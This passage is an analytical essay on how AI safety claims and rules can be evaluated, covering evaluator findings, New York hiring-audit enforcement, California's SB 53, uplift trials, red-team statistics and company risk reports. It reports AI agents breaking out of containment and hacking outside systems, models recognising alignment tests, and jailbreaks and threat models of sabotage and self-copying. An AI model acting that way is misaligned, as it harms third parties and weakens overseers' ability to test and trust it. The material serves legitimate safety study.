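Outsiders can't see private repairs, so the figure doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the significant findings. If companies quietly repaired half of the 154, they responded to 57% of the findings rather than 14%. A company may have a good reason not to announce a repair, since the announcement can help attackers find weaknesses in older models.

A company's silence about a reported flaw is stronger evidence that it ignored the flaw if companies usually credit evaluators for repairs. Suppose companies publicly credit the evaluator for 30% of the repairs they make. Then 70% of repaired flaws and all ignored ones would produce no public credit. Someone who initially thought repair and neglect equally likely should, after seeing no credit, be only 59% confident that the company ignored the flaw. If companies credited evaluators for 90% of repairs, that figure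 would be 91%.

The evaluations may not have caused all 25 documented responses either, because a company might credit an institute for a change it had already planned. The study also has no comparison group, so we don't know what companies would have done without the reports, or how often they act on problems that their own testers find. If they acted on only 5% of those, 14% would be comparatively high. Some findings were also recent. Companies had at most three and a half months to respond to one from August 2026 before the study came out.

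Casper co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which argues for more outside access, and a long proposal for audits of AI companies. The study's conclusion, that companies should face formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs, fits views he already held. Those views matter most for the judgement calls, such as whether a response was "proportionate". Someone with different views could recode a sample of the findings and see how many labels change. Because the definition requires public documentation, a company can also refute an entry by pointing to an announcement that the researchers missed.

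The companies describe outside evaluation more modestly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents it as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that third-party assessments may help to confirm such claims "in appropriate contexts". By that standard, an evaluation that confirms a true claim succeeds even if it changes nothing. But the evaluators had found a significant problem in each of the 179 cases, so they were not just confirming claims.

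*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, had already predicted that even companies' own evaluation results probably wouldn't affect their safeguards or release decisions much in practice. The 86% is consistent with that prediction, but it is also roughly consistent with companies making many repairs and rarely discussing them.

### When a finding did lead to a change

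In September 2025, OpenAI described a clear case of outside testing leading it to change a product. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. They combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI said some of these led to engineering fixes or further training of its filters.

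These findings resembled ordinary software bugs: each was specific, and the company could reproduce it and fix it without giving up the product. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes borrowing the conventions of software security, in which outsiders submit standard flaw reports and companies run programmes to receive them. It also points out that outside evaluators currently lack legal protection.

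A finding that a model sometimes deceives the people supervising it is harder to respond to, because nobody has a fix for that. The company may have to delay a release or change how it trains the model. Companies do sometimes make such changes. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards, to improve safety. But they did so after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved, which is different from acting on an evaluator's warning before anything goes wrong.

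### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of the AI tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool for race and gender bias every year, and the employer must post the audit publicly and include a notice with the job listing.

The audits compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. According to AI Audits USA, a website about the law, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination.

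In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices from 13. The law gives employers a great deal of discretion to decide whether their software is covered, so an employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The paper calls this situation "null compliance", and it means that the roughly 95% of employers with no audit report found can't all be counted as breaking the law.

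The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which is unknown. If all of them did, the rate was 5%. If 100 did, it was 18%, and if only 18 did, it was 100%. Employers' discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results found a reason not to publish.

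The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, but state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA. From the city's figures alone, the law would have seemed to be working well. The city has since promised more active enforcement.

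The law was also weak because, according to city guidance, it does not require employers to take any particular action after a bad result, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. Applicants were supposed to provide part of the pressure to change, but researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports found that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices (Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes their study). Someone applying for 50 jobs is unlikely to compare 50 tables of impact ratios, and may need work too much to avoid an employer with bad results.

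None of this measures whether the law reduced discrimination. Researchers could test that in the next city that adopts such a law by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, before and after the law takes effect, and doing the same in a city without one.

### California's first year

Senate Bill 53, which requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough account of how to implement it. The paper describes the law partly as a way to produce evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, while government bodies get powers to check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

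Some of the report's contributors have a stake in its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the expert group whose recommendations shaped the law, has since joined Anthropic. One adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the state office that receives incident reports. They presumably know the law well but may be inclined to think it worthwhile.

The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached, although these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. The timing suggests that the rules had some effect on what companies wrote, but it is weaker evidence that they changed what companies did.

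Chinese developers offer a rough comparison. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one at or before launch. The gap between Chinese and American companies may have little to do with SB 53. Most of the period came before the law, many of the releases may have been minor, and the companies could have run tests without publishing them. A fairer test would apply the same count to American releases before and after January 2026.

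Outsiders can verify only part of what companies disclose. If a company publishes a commitment, they can compare it with the published results, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, did in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's allegation that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control.

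But the most useful documents are confidential. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, public records requests cannot be used to obtain incident reports, companies' assessments of risk from their internal use of models, or whistleblowers' reports. Some of this secrecy is justified, since an incident report could describe a weakness that can still be exploited, but it means the public has to trust officials to check on companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* is more favourable to the law but also concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and more information about serious incidents.

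Reporting rules can miss serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state said this did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. An official count of reportable incidents could therefore have stayed at zero despite one of the year's best-known safety failures. The next month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

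To estimate the law's effect on harm, researchers would need incident counts that include near misses, use the same definitions every year, and come with a measure of how much people used the models. Even then, a rising count could mean that companies had become more dangerous or had started reporting honestly. Comparing California with other states, which could work for chatbot reminders, won't help much here because a developer usually releases the same model everywhere. The state could more easily measure the earlier steps: how many serious problems companies disclosed, how long each one went unfixed, and whether the fix passed a retest.

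### Better rules for audits

The evidence from New York most clearly supports a rule that employers can't escape notice by filing nothing. Every company that might be covered should have to file at least a signed statement saying that it uses no such tool or explaining why its tool is exempt. An official could then check a random sample of the statements. This would cost little, and a missing audit would become evidence of a violation.

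An equivalent rule for frontier AI should give a company a fixed time after an evaluator reports a significant problem to fix it, restrict access to the model, or explain why it will do neither. The regulator would see the full answer, and the public would see a version without details that could help attackers. The Belfer study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether companies ignore findings, though it doesn't show that they do. This rule would let outsiders see how companies respond, whether or not companies ignore findings now.

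Someone also has to check the repair. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document its corrections and submit them to the verifier and a public oversight body. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check whether the repair caused new faults. Companies should not be able to veto the results, though a short delay is reasonable while they close a security hole.

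Two new California laws support outside evaluation of AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that go further, including state-set baseline standards, wider incident reporting, and compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Compulsory testing should produce more findings, but it does not by itself determine how companies respond to them.

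The most ambitious proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote. It proposes that auditors examine whole companies as well as models, with access to internal records and staff. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two are not yet feasible. An audit's conclusions would lapse once changes to the model or its safeguards made them unreliable. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would audit the auditors, as one does for American accounting firms.

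The case for this plan rests mostly on reasoning about how it would work and on analogies with finance and other industries, and several of the people who wrote it work for organisations that evaluate AI. Some parts of the plan address failures that have already happened. For instance, New York's inaccurate compliance reviews are a good reason to check reviewers' work. Cotra raises a more basic difficulty. Financial auditors verify claims in a standard form, but AI companies do not make standard claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and nobody has a settled method for measuring that risk. Even an auditor with complete access could have nothing precise to confirm or refute. Rules could help by requiring companies to make claims that a test could prove wrong, such as "no outside team will defeat this filter within 200 hours".

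Evaluators could test the duty to answer before a legislature imposes it. They would report every finding to the company immediately, but for a random half they would also set a public deadline for a response. After 90 days they would retest every finding without warning the company. If companies normally repair half of such problems and a deadline raises that to 70%, the trial would need about 90 findings in each group to detect the difference, or more if findings from the same company tend to have the same outcome. That is about as many significant findings as Casper and colleagues collected over three and a half years, so several institutes would have to pool theirs. They should leave out the most dangerous flaws, which should always have a deadline.

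## How can a safeguard against a rare catastrophe be tested?

Nobody has yet used an AI model to kill thousands of people, but this is very weak evidence that the safeguards against it work. Suppose such a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year without the safeguards and a 0.1% chance with them. The chance of three catastrophe-free years is then 97.0% without the safeguards and 99.7% with them, a likelihood ratio of about 1.03. A randomised trial can't help either, since it would need millions of cases to study even a harm that strikes one case in 100,000.

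Researchers test the steps that lead to the catastrophe. For a model to contribute to a biological attack despite a filter, someone has to want a weapon, ask the model for help, get past the filter, receive help that makes a real difference, and then build and use the weapon. Researchers can measure how often testers get past a filter and how much a model's help improves people's work, but they know far less about how many people would attempt an attack.

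### Does the model's help make a difference?

For uplift trials such as Active Site's laboratory study of novices, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people with ordinary tools, people with those tools plus the AI, and the AI alone. People without the AI should keep their search engines, because otherwise the AI's measured benefit would include information anyone can find online. Testing the AI alone shows whether the people added anything or just passed on its answers.

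Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If 4% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it, the uplift is 5. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, instead of the usual 80%, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They also want researchers to decide beforehand how much uplift would be acceptable and test whether the true figure is below that, rather than report a non-significant result as "no difference".

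The success rates in Active Site's trial were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a ratio of about 0.8. With only nine successes in all, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold uplift, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give of an effect worth worrying about, but it can't rule out a doubling. Detecting a doubling reliably would have taken about 530 people per group. Active Site also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

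A trial on paper had a more worrying result. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported an experiment in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average and those without it 25%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. The two results are compatible, because a good plan doesn't give anyone manual skill or the experience to notice that a cell culture has gone wrong. But a company that had run only one of these trials could have badly misjudged the step it didn't test.

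Vaccaro and colleagues find that earlier studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked control groups, or scored results in ways that can't be compared. Their own uplift ratio is also unreliable in small trials. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the uplift is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. But this can easily happen by chance. If 1% of people would succeed whether or not they had AI, a trial of Active Site's size would produce an infinite uplift about a quarter of the time.

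Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so the value of every trial depends on how well results on a substitute task predict results on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking how well the substitute predicts results on other harmless tasks. As an example of a passing standard, they propose that results on the substitute should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. That would be a useful start, but a substitute could pass with almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and the step from harmless tasks to a weapon would remain untested.

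An uplift trial can also test a safeguard if researchers add a group that uses the same model with its filters on. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 40% with the unguarded model and 16% with the guarded one. The filters have removed 24 of the 30 percentage points of uplift, or 80%. If the unguarded model gives no uplift, the filters have nothing to remove, and the trial can't show whether they would work on a more capable model. Volunteers may also give up trying to get past the filters sooner than a terrorist would, which would make the filters look more effective than they are.

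### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic describes its position on biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity." Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

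The easy tests gave good evidence of safety while models were failing them, because a model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Passing is much less informative, because a model that passes may still be no help in a laboratory. Once models improved enough to pass, Anthropic could no longer use the results as evidence that they were safe, and it had little new evidence that they were dangerous.

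Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it says its uncertainty weakened its case for other companies and governments to do the same.

Developers could get faster answers by predicting uplift instead of running a new trial. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a statistical model that relates the uplift measured in past trials to the AI models' scores on cheap public benchmarks. The developer of a new version would estimate its uplift from its scores and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the estimate was high. This could work for minor updates. For big advances, the estimate depends on extrapolating from past trials, and a benchmark stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks.

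Another option, already used in medicine, is to keep one trial running and change what it tests. During the Covid pandemic, Britain's RECOVERY trial randomly assigned hospital patients to several treatments, compared each with the same usual-care group, and added or dropped treatments as evidence came in. It took about 100 days to find that a cheap steroid saved lives. A standing uplift trial could recruit novices every month, give them the newest model and keep the tasks the same. Researchers would also have to keep recruiting a comparison group without AI, because search engines and public information change too. The laboratory work would still take weeks, but researchers would not have to spend months setting up the trial each time.

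### Counting failed attacks

Red-teaming means having people or software try to defeat a safeguard. It is the most direct test of whether a filter works, but a string of failed attacks is easy to misread. If every trial is independent and comes at random from the same population, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

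If a filter stops all 3,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests in a test, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A filter with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would have only a 5% chance of stopping all 3,000 (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times), and a worse filter would have a smaller chance. This limit may still be too high, because if people make a million dangerous requests a year, a failure rate of 0.1% lets 1,000 through.

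The bigger problem is that attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the filter. A test of 3,000 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding no failures, and the developer would then report a failure rate below 0.1%, which is true of random wordings. But once an attacker finds a wording that works, the filter fails every time they use it, and they can post it online for others to use.

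Counting attackers makes more sense than counting requests. If 30 independent teams each spend 200 hours on a filter and none defeats it, the rule of three suggests that up to 10% of similar teams might still succeed. Lowering that figure to 1% would take 300 teams. Even then, the result applies only to teams with similar skills, tools and patience, and a state laboratory might have more of all three. This is one reason a claim about a safeguard should specify whom the safeguard is supposed to stop and for how long.

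Software can make far more attempts to break a safeguard than people can. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing a red-teaming method, probably with a lot of automation, that would surpass the combined contributions of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Such a comparison shows which search is better, but it doesn't by itself show how many weaknesses both missed.

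Ecologists count fish with a method that can also give a rough estimate of that number. Suppose the bounty finds 30 weaknesses, the software finds 40, and 20 are the same. The software has found two-thirds of the bounty's weaknesses, so its 40 are presumably about two-thirds of all the weaknesses, which puts the total at about 60. The two searches have found 50 different weaknesses, so about ten remain. If only five were the same, the estimated total would be 240, with 175 still unknown. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Weaknesses that are hard for people to find may be hard for software too, and the software may have learned from the bounty's results. In both cases, the real number remaining would be higher than the estimate.

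Red-teaming also tests a filter only where testers encounter it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). A classifier can stop every attack in a test and still offer no protection against traffic that doesn't pass through it. Finding that traffic requires an inventory of the system's traffic rather than a stronger attack.

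### When a successful attack produces nothing usable

Red-teamers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used software to make 225 attacks each on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded. One researcher then read all 227 responses that it had counted as successes and looked for specific, usable instructions for causing harm.

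| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the AI judge counted as successful | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Attacks that produced usable harmful content | 45.8% | 0% |

The AI judge had often counted Claude's refusals as successful attacks because they were carefully structured and seemed to engage with the request. A company that had promised to keep successful attacks below 1% would have met that limit by the reader's count but far exceeded it by the judge's.

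The zero is uncertain because one person read each response once and kept no record of the individual decisions. When Riegler and colleagues had two automated graders apply a published rubric that gives some credit for partial help, the graders rated 4.9% and 11.6% of Claude's responses as harmful, against 44.0% and 42.7% of GPT-4o's. The difference between the models therefore looks real, but Claude's exact figure depends on how much help a grader counts as harmful. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures are more useful for showing how grading affects results than for judging current safeguards.

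The true rates of usable content could also be higher than those in the table, because nobody read the responses that the judge had counted as failures. Riegler and colleagues cite a study in which some small models that looked safe in simple tests were very vulnerable to attacks tailored to them.

Even usable content may give an attacker nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone to comply. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak that let a model find software flaws. It replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Riegler and colleagues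 point out that the two sides had no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale that scores such jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool would produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time. This applies the logic of an uplift trial to red-teaming by measuring what the attacker gained compared with the next best option.

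Testing a model on its own can also mislead evaluators about what a safeguard protects against. In their other experiment, Riegler and colleagues built a system around a very small model, and it found all nine of the weaknesses they had planted in a piece of software. Without the components they had written by hand, the same model found none that they could confirm by crashing the software, and it pointed to the right line of code for only two. Most of the system's ability therefore came from those components, and a rule restricting access to the strongest models would not have affected it.

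### Arguments that the overall risk is low

Companies combine results like these into an argument about total risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July. Its longest argument is about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In the worst case, a model with access to an organisation's systems could sabotage safety research or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

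The argument consists of eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine oversight without detection), that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that Anthropic would probably stop most harmful actions in time. The claim about covert capabilities supports several of the others. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, but this is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown signs.

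How strongly a passed alignment test supports safety depends on whether a dangerous model can hide its aims. To use invented numbers, suppose a safe model passes Anthropic's alignment tests 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that can't hide its aims passes 10% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favour of safety. If the dangerous model can hide its aims and passes 90% of the time, the ratio falls to barely above 1.

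METR reviewed this part of the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

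The low rating can't show whether a safeguard works if the risk would also be rated low without it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it tried. If it did try, the risk would be 1% with no safeguards and 0.1% with safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten. Both figures might count as low. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to do it, the figures become 50% and 5%. A company that had treated the earlier rating as proof that its monitoring worked would discover the mistake only when the risk was much higher.

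thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises Anthropic for conceding objections without changing its conclusions. Some of the topics that the blogger goes through are failures of control in Anthropic's own operations, including an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An admission like that should lower the estimate for at least one step of the argument. If the overall rating stays the same, readers need to know which other step made up for it.

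In November METR reviewed another part of the report, on the risk that AI might speed up AI research so much that no one can manage it. METR had much better access this time, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

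That threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It told METR privately that its central estimate was just under two times and that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

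METR also made its own estimate for October 2026. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty moved the estimate to between 1.1 and 2.9. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but this doesn't speed up model improvement by the same factor, because a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster can still wait just as long for the training run. The evidence can't show whether the true figure is above or below two, so a requirement that begins at exactly two could begin at almost any time.

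Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The public therefore has METR's judgement without the reasons for it, so that judgement is a form of endorsement.

METR's endorsement is more credible than most because METR has shown that it is willing to disagree. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". But METR later agreed with a claim about total risk, and that agreement does not establish that any particular safeguard works.

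### Models that recognise a test

Unlike crash-test dummies, AI models can identify a situation as a possible test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it increasingly appears in models' reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

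If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, researchers will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it takes a harmful action 10% of the time when it doesn't think it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognizes 96% of the tests, researchers will see harmful actions in only 0.4% of them, a rate 25 times too low. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that rate without correcting it.

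Given the 96% figure, a clean result could reflect either good behaviour or recognition of the test, and the developer needs further evidence to tell which. The figure doesn't show that recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, because a model can mention the possibility of a test and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic accepts in its Risk Report that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

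An incident at the institute gives some evidence on both sides. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. This did not lower the rate of attacks, which suggests that a mistaken belief about the target was not the whole explanation, although the model may not have believed the message. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate could reflect better training, better detection of tests,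 or both.

Researchers can try to find out whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test by running the same scenario in several versions, some with obvious signs of a test and others built from real work with real files. If misbehaviour stays equally rare as the signs disappear, recognition is probably not the reason it is rare. If misbehaviour rises, the most realistic version gives the best estimate of how often it would happen in real use, though even that may be too low.

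Another check is how a model behaves in ordinary use, which avoids some of the problems of artificial tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR said it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using it for weeks without a major incident. But by the rule of three, four weeks without an incident rule out only rates above about three every four weeks, or 39 a year. Such a record therefore provides little evidence about a disaster that might happen once in ten years, or about a model that waits for a better opportunity.

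### What near misses can add

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence because they are more common than catastrophes and happen in the real world rather than in a test designed to resemble it.

Anthropic's 2026 search for incidents involving its models shows how much the count depends on who looks and where. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the evaluations and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The next month, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then widened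 the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

The wider search makes it less likely that those transcripts contain many similar incidents. But finding all four known cases is a small test of the method, since a search that misses half of all incidents would still do so about 6% of the time. Anthropic could test the method better by hiding a few hundred realistic incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. Because Claude did the second stage of the review, some of the planted incidents should show a Claude model trying to disguise what it did.

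A count of near misses also needs a denominator. Nine incidents in 43 runs is a rate of 21%, with a plausible range from about 11% to 35%. Another count is four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts came from work in which the model had no chance to break into anything, so the rate is almost no guide to how a model behaves when it does have the chance. A more useful denominator would be the number of hacking evaluations that had internet access by mistake.

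Nuclear regulators use near misses to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed incidents at power plants and calculated the chance that each would have led to reactor core damage, given the equipment still working. If four incidents in a year each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, together they represent about 0.004 expected core damage accidents. Analysts can see whether that total is rising long before such an accident happens, and which safeguard prevented the worst outcome in each incident.

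The method works reasonably well for reactors because engineers know how the parts connect and how often pumps and valves fail. For AI incidents, most of the probabilities would have to come from experts with no proven record of estimating them. A regulator could still use the part that needs no probabilities by recording, for every incident, which safeguards were on, which were off, and what stopped the harm.

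The usual cyber safeguards were off in the hacking evaluations, so the incidents show what the models may do without them, but not whether the safeguards would have helped. Researchers could find out by rebuilding the scenarios in a sealed copy of the internet and running them with the safeguards on and off. If the model attacks outsiders in 21% of runs without the safeguards and in 5% with them, about 65 runs of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers should also record how often the model still completes the permitted exercise, because a safeguard that blocks every hacking task would prevent the attacks without distinguishing authorised targets from unauthorised ones.

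## How much evidence should be required before a rule is imposed?

Testing a safeguard well can take years, and legislators often have to decide whether to require it before anyone has done so. If they act on weak evidence, they may impose an expensive rule that does nothing, but if they wait, people may suffer harm that the rule would have prevented. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from an international review of AI safety.

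### Evidence first, or rules that produce it?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024, saying that the state's approach to AI had to be based on empirical evidence and science. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published by 17 researchers the same year, argued that any "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks behind it. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep to existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of older computer systems.

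Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote all three in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and warn that a high bar would lead governments to neglect some risks. They argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study openly racist output more than subtler prejudice because it is easier to measure. And a new kind of disaster leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that killed its crew in 1986, and nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

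They also argue from history. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but the companies kept calling for more research. American cigarette packets first carried a health warning in 1966, and it said only that smoking "may be hazardous". Bommasani and colleagues add the example of energy companies, whose scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while the companies publicly stressed the uncertainty.

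These cases show that an industry can use calls for evidence to cause delay, so it is worth asking who is making them. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 researchers had business ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. The group listed commercial ties when it published again in 2025. But the tobacco companies were hiding evidence that already existed. Some of the missing evidence about AI catastrophes may not exist anywhere, so forcing companies to disclose their evidence would not be enough.

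Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think ignorance is a reason to impose process rules, because those rules can supply the missing information.

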